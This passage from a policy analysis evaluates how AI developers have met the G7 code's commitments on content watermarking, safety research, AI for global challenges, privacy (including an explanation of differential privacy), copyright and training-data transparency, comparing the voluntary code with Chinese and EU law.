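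ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, such as having a policy, assessing risks and impacts, assigning responsibilities and auditing itself. An independent body can certify that an organization meets them, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. A certificate is better evidence than an unchecked answer in the reporting framework, since an auditor has looked at the processes. But it is little evidence of compliance with Action 7, because a company could hold a valid certificate and leave all of its output unmarked, provided that it had considered the matter and documented its decision.

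The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognizes a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law, which gives these standards more force than ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the draft on quality management only reached public consultation that October. In June 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which these standards mainly support. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The EU could not wait that long for standards on content marking, so it used a code of practice instead.

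### Where law has overtaken Action 7

China acted first, with labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a mandatory national standard. The standard prescribes where a visible label goes and how large it is, or how long it stays on screen. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one, which partly solves the problem of lost records. But the rules also reduce privacy. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. The content number could also let a provider trace a file back to an account, which is close to what WITNESS fears.

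In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems new to the market. Older systems had a grace period until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), which has now ended. Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

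The EU's code of practice on marking is separate from the one for general-purpose AI. It explains how providers can comply, on the premise that no single technique is good enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that providers should apply at least two layers of marking to most content. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* identifies these as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and describes fingerprinting and logging as optional. The media standards body IPTC (2026) notes that signatories also agree to keep existing marks where feasible when their systems transform someone else's content, and to forbid users from deliberately removing them. Very short texts are exempt. Uuk gives the threshold as 200 tokens, about the length at which OpenAI's detector still misses one passage in five.

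Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate. Hamamoto found Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories in September, but not xAI.

The AI Act has a feasibility clause much like the G7's, requiring solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The main difference is that the Code lets the company decide what is feasible, while under the AI Act a regulator can disagree and impose a fine.

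The EU AI Act seems to have mattered more than anything in Action 7. The Code had been in place for two years when the Future of Life Institute found no text watermarks at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs within about two months of the EU deadline, and both cited the AI Act as the reason. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on the day the grace period ended, described a text watermark. Better techniques probably contributed, but Google had been marking Gemini's text since 2024, so the delay elsewhere was not purely technical.

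Whether people outside the EU benefit depends on how each company builds its system. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI leaves ChatGPT's text unmarked by default outside the EU, including in Japan, where the G7 launched the Hiroshima process. Action 7 applies equally in Japan and France, and OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a watermark is infeasible in one country while using it in another. It could still cite Action 7's qualifier "where appropriate", since it has doubts about the watermark's reliability and says it wants to learn from the European rollout first.

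## Research, global challenges, and protection of data and intellectual property

Companies rarely publish what share of their research goes to safety, so it is hard to check whether they give it priority, as the G7 wanted in Action 8. It is much easier to check whether an image carries a signed record, which anyone with the right software can do.

### Safety research without a number

In Action 8, the G7 named research aims that go well beyond accidents and misuse:

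- upholding democratic values and respecting human rights
- protecting children and vulnerable groups
- safeguarding privacy and intellectual property
- avoiding harmful bias
- avoiding misinformation, disinformation and the manipulation of information

A separate sentence lists environmental and climate impacts among the risks that organizations should "proactively manage". A company could arguably manage these impacts without doing any research, for example by buying cleaner electricity.

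Action 8 uses the word "prioritize" without setting a budget share, baseline or deadline, so the word can be read in opposite ways. If a developer doubles its safety researchers from 50 to 100 while its whole research staff grows from 500 to 2,000, the share working on safety falls from 10% to 5%. The company could call this prioritizing and a critic could call it neglect, because Action 8 does not specify whether the number of researchers or their share of the staff is what counts.

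Like Actions 6 and 7, Action 8 borrows heavily from the White House commitments, which probably explains its use of the verb "commit". The companies that made those commitments had also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the closest that passage came to a promise about staff, but the G7 left this out.

The OECD's questionnaire made the aims harder to follow up. In version 1, the OECD based its main question about research on a list of topics from Action 1, such as security, bias and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs). That list does not include children, democratic values or human rights. OpenAI wrote about child safety and elections, but in answer to other questions.

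Companies mostly described kinds of research and gave few figures. Google reported more than 300 papers on "responsible AI", without a time period, and said many of them bear on managing risk. It also said it co-founded a fund that gives grants to safety researchers, but not how much it contributed. OpenAI listed work on robustness, interpretability, fairness and misuse, along with grants to outsiders. When the OECD asked about its projects and investments in safety research, OpenAI referred readers to its answer on watermarks and signed records. The only amount in that answer is $2 million, for a fund shared with Microsoft for public education about AI. Anthropic answered all four research questions by naming sections of its website.

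No large developer seems to have published a company-wide total for safety research spending or staff in 2025 or 2026. Companies do publish figures for money they give away. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for an alignment research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. Such grants provide little evidence about a company's internal safety research.

In July 2023, before the Code was published, OpenAI made the best-known promise of a share of resources for safety research. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got it, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the team. Companies may have learned from this not to publish percentages, but people could tell that OpenAI had fallen short only because it had published one.

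After reading the first 20 reports, the OECD concluded that investment in AI safety is growing. That may well be true, but the OECD gave no figures, and there were no earlier reports to compare these with.

### AI for global challenges

In Action 9, the G7 called on developers to prioritize AI systems that address the climate crisis, global health and education, in support of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. UN members adopted these 17 goals in 2015, with a target date of 2030. The goals have official indicators, such as maternal deaths per 100,000 births. The G7 did not ask companies to use these indicators in their reports, so companies can link almost any work to the goals. When asked for projects that support the goals, Anthropic pointed to a web page about its public benefit work and highlighted Constitutional AI, its method of training a model to follow written principles.

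The G7 also wanted companies to support digital literacy so that students and workers can benefit from AI and understand its limits. Google reported committing $120 million to AI education and training, one of the few large sums in any of these reports, but did not give a time period or the number of people reached. OpenAI cited its OpenAI Academy, which offers free courses and events, and guidance for families written with the nonprofit Common Sense Media.

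Google's climate example was Flood Hub, which forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead. Google reported in April 2025 that it was helping to protect over 460 million people in over 80 countries. But Google had announced the same reach in May 2023, five months before the G7 published the Code, and had run its first pilot in India in 2018. Bhatia (2024), presenting Google's work to the UN, also gave the figure of 80 countries. Google extended the forecasts to about 100 countries in late 2024, but a better forecasting model is a more likely reason than a voluntary code. Flood Hub is also a specialized forecasting system, so it is doubtful whether it counts as an "advanced AI system".

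For health, Google cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers look for drugs and vaccines. According to Google, more than two million researchers have used it, 30% of them in the developing world. Google DeepMind opened AlphaFold's code and predictions to scientists in 2021, before the Code. AlphaFold 3 came out after the Code, in May 2024, but Google DeepMind did not release its code until November, after many scientists objected. Google's report described AlphaFold 3 as having "open code and weights", but researchers have to apply for the weights and may not use them commercially.

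Neither project was started because of the Code. The Code might have influenced some later ones, such as OpenAI's program, which gives money and technical help to eight nonprofits in Africa and Asia. But OpenAI did not credit the Code for it, and companies have plenty of other reasons to support good causes.

There is still a reasonable case for including Action 9 in a safety code. Most countries will never build frontier models but will live with their effects, and a code containing only precautions offers these countries little. Digital literacy is also a safety measure, because people who know that a chatbot can invent facts are less likely to act on an invented one.

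The objection is that forecasting floods does not make a chatbot safer, and a report full of good causes may give readers a better impression of a company's safety work than it deserves. Bogen and colleagues found "promotional framing" in the reports of some smaller developers, who used them to display their compliance expertise and gain visibility. They were describing whole reports by small firms, not Google's or OpenAI's answers on Action 9. Still, the OECD practically invites promotion with its questions on Action 9. All four in version 1 end with "Please provide examples", and the OECD does not ask for results or for projects that failed.

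Accounts of AI's effect on the climate can be one-sided. Bhatia told the UN that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10% by 2030, citing a study that Google had commissioned. Google's own emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, largely because of its data centers and supply chain. However, Google did cite research on the lifetime emissions of its AI chips in its report under the Code. OpenAI, asked about "socio-economic and/or environmental risks", wrote only about economics.

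Better evidence is sometimes available. OpenAI's examples included Rori, a math tutor that pupils in Ghana and Sierra Leone use over WhatsApp. In a 2024 study of about 1,000 pupils in Ghana, Henkel and colleagues found that those using Rori improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than those who did not, a large effect for an education program. OpenAI left out this result and wrote that Rori works "by making learning fun".

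### Data quality and privacy

The G7 combined data quality, privacy and intellectual property in Action 11, although a company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a dataset of carefully chosen books could be of excellent quality but consist entirely of pirated copies. The OECD gave each subject its own question in version 1, and three of the largest developers answered as follows.

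| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(d) Data quality and bias | Refers to the Model Report on its website | Filters training data under its strictest safety policies; tags some of it for toxicity | Filters out some harmful content and personal information; does most of its effective work later in training |
| 2(e) Intellectual property | Refers to the Model Report and the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lets websites opt out of AI training | Excludes sites it has identified as hosting pirated content; honors opt-outs; removes duplicates; filters outputs |
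| 2(f) Privacy | Refers to its Transparency Hub and Privacy Center | Bars outputs that reveal harmful personal details, such as Social Security numbers | Filters training data; trains models to refuse requests for private information; offers users data controls |

On data quality, the G7 treated bias as a problem to fix in the data. OpenAI partly disagreed, replying that filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context, so most of the effective testing and correction happens after the initial training. That seems right, but neither Google nor OpenAI reported how much data its filters removed or whether bias fell.

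Bogen and colleagues found that companies generally wrote that they had policies on privacy but gave little detail on how they obscure personal details in training data. This detail matters because language models can memorize parts of their training data, including a phone number that appeared on a single web page. A model trained to refuse requests for phone numbers may still have that number in its weights, and a user may be able to extract it with the right prompt.

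### What differential privacy guarantees

The G7 suggested "privacy-preserving training techniques" as one measure. Differential privacy, the best understood of these, limits how much any single record can affect the finished model.

Imagine two training runs on datasets D and D′, which are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, whichever dataset has the extra record, the following holds for every set S of models that training might produce:

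Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that training on D produces a model in S. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far this can differ from the probability for D′, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

With ε = 2, the factor e² is about 7.4. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, what the attacker learns from the model can't justify an estimate above 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or about 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach about 7% at most. Real attacks usually fall short of these limits. With ε = 10, the first limit would be 99.995%, which is hardly a guarantee.

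To get such a guarantee, developers change how the model learns:

1. For each training example, software calculates how that example would adjust the model.
2. It shrinks any adjustment that is larger than a fixed limit.
3. It adds up the adjustments from a large batch of examples and mixes in random noise.
4. It updates the model with the noisy total.

The noise hides what any one example contributed. It also blurs what the examples have in common, so the developer needs much larger batches and more computing power to get a model of the same quality.

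In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google also prompted the model with 50-token openings from its training documents and found no sign that it could continue them from memory. The training method reduced VaultGemma's performance to about that of ordinary models of similar size from roughly five years earlier. No developer seems to have trained a frontier model with this method.

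VaultGemma's guarantee is also limited because it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, rather than people. If your address appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for all ten together weakens to ε = 20 (e²⁰ is about 485 million). The method therefore protects a detail that appears once far better than one that appears many times across the web.

Google did not mention differential privacy in its answer to question 2(f), five months before it released VaultGemma. In version 2.0, the OECD lists differential privacy in a checkbox for privacy-enhancing technologies, along with synthetic data and two other techniques. A company that ticks the box can name the technique it uses and give a value for ε in the required description of its privacy measures, but it does not have to, and a claim to use differential privacy means very little without that value.

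### Copyright, from encouragement to law

The G7 only "encouraged" safeguards for copyright, which left companies wide discretion, as their answers to question 2(e) show. OpenAI gave the fullest account of the three, including measures such as removing duplicates, which makes a model less likely to memorize a passage because the passage appears fewer times in the training data. Google relied mainly on opt-outs through robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may collect from a website. An opt-out doesn't affect pages that a company has already copied or pirated copies on other websites.

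Anthropic referred readers to the training-data section of a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and limits. In June 2025, two months after Anthropic filed its report, a US judge found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Anthropic had downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, before the Code existed, but the question about protecting copyrighted content was still an obvious place to explain what it had done with them. A company being sued has good reasons to say nothing, and a voluntary questionnaire can do little to make it disclose more.

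The EU is far more specific. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to:

- write a copyright policy, apply it and assign responsibility for it
- avoid getting around paywalls and other technical protections when they collect web pages
- exclude websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognized as persistent commercial infringers
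- respect robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works
- give rightsholders a contact point and deal with their complaints

Signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signs. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them, up to the same maximum as for unmarked AI content.

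The OECD's version 2.0 is somewhat closer to the EU list. It has boxes for companies to report that they have a copyright policy, keep pirate sites out of their training data, respect opt-outs and give creators a contact point. One other box is for training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the data, and another is for preparing data in a "transformative" way. Both terms come from American arguments about fair use, so a company that ticks these boxes is stating a legal defense rather than reporting a safeguard.

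### What developers disclose about training data

The G7 also suggested transparency as a measure in Action 11. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an outside check led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the first 18 indicators concern training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point on three of them: how it acquires data, how websites can block its crawler, and how it tells users that their chats may be used for training. On 11 others, including the size of the dataset, its mix of languages and the main sources of licensed data, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

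Google and OpenAI did worse on the first indicator, which covers how a developer acquires its data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives the company no point for replying that it uses "most of these industry methods". OpenAI mentioned public, partner and user data and also got zero, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

The scoring is strict. Anthropic named two ways it processes data, deduplication and classification, but lost the point because the word "including" left open whether there were more. Strictness alone doesn't explain the average overall score of about 41 out of 100, though, since IBM scored 95. IBM has less at stake in the race for the most capable model, which may make it easier to be open, but its score shows that a commercial developer can disclose most of what the index covers.

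Anthropic also argued that naming its licensed sources would not necessarily make development more responsible. That is a fair point about safety, but it is less convincing for copyright, because authors can't object to a use they don't know about. The EU's training-data summary will help them only partly. A large provider has to list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, and give the size of its data in broad bands. It does not have to name the publishers that licensed data to it or list individual works, so a novelist still can't look up whether a particular book is in the training data.
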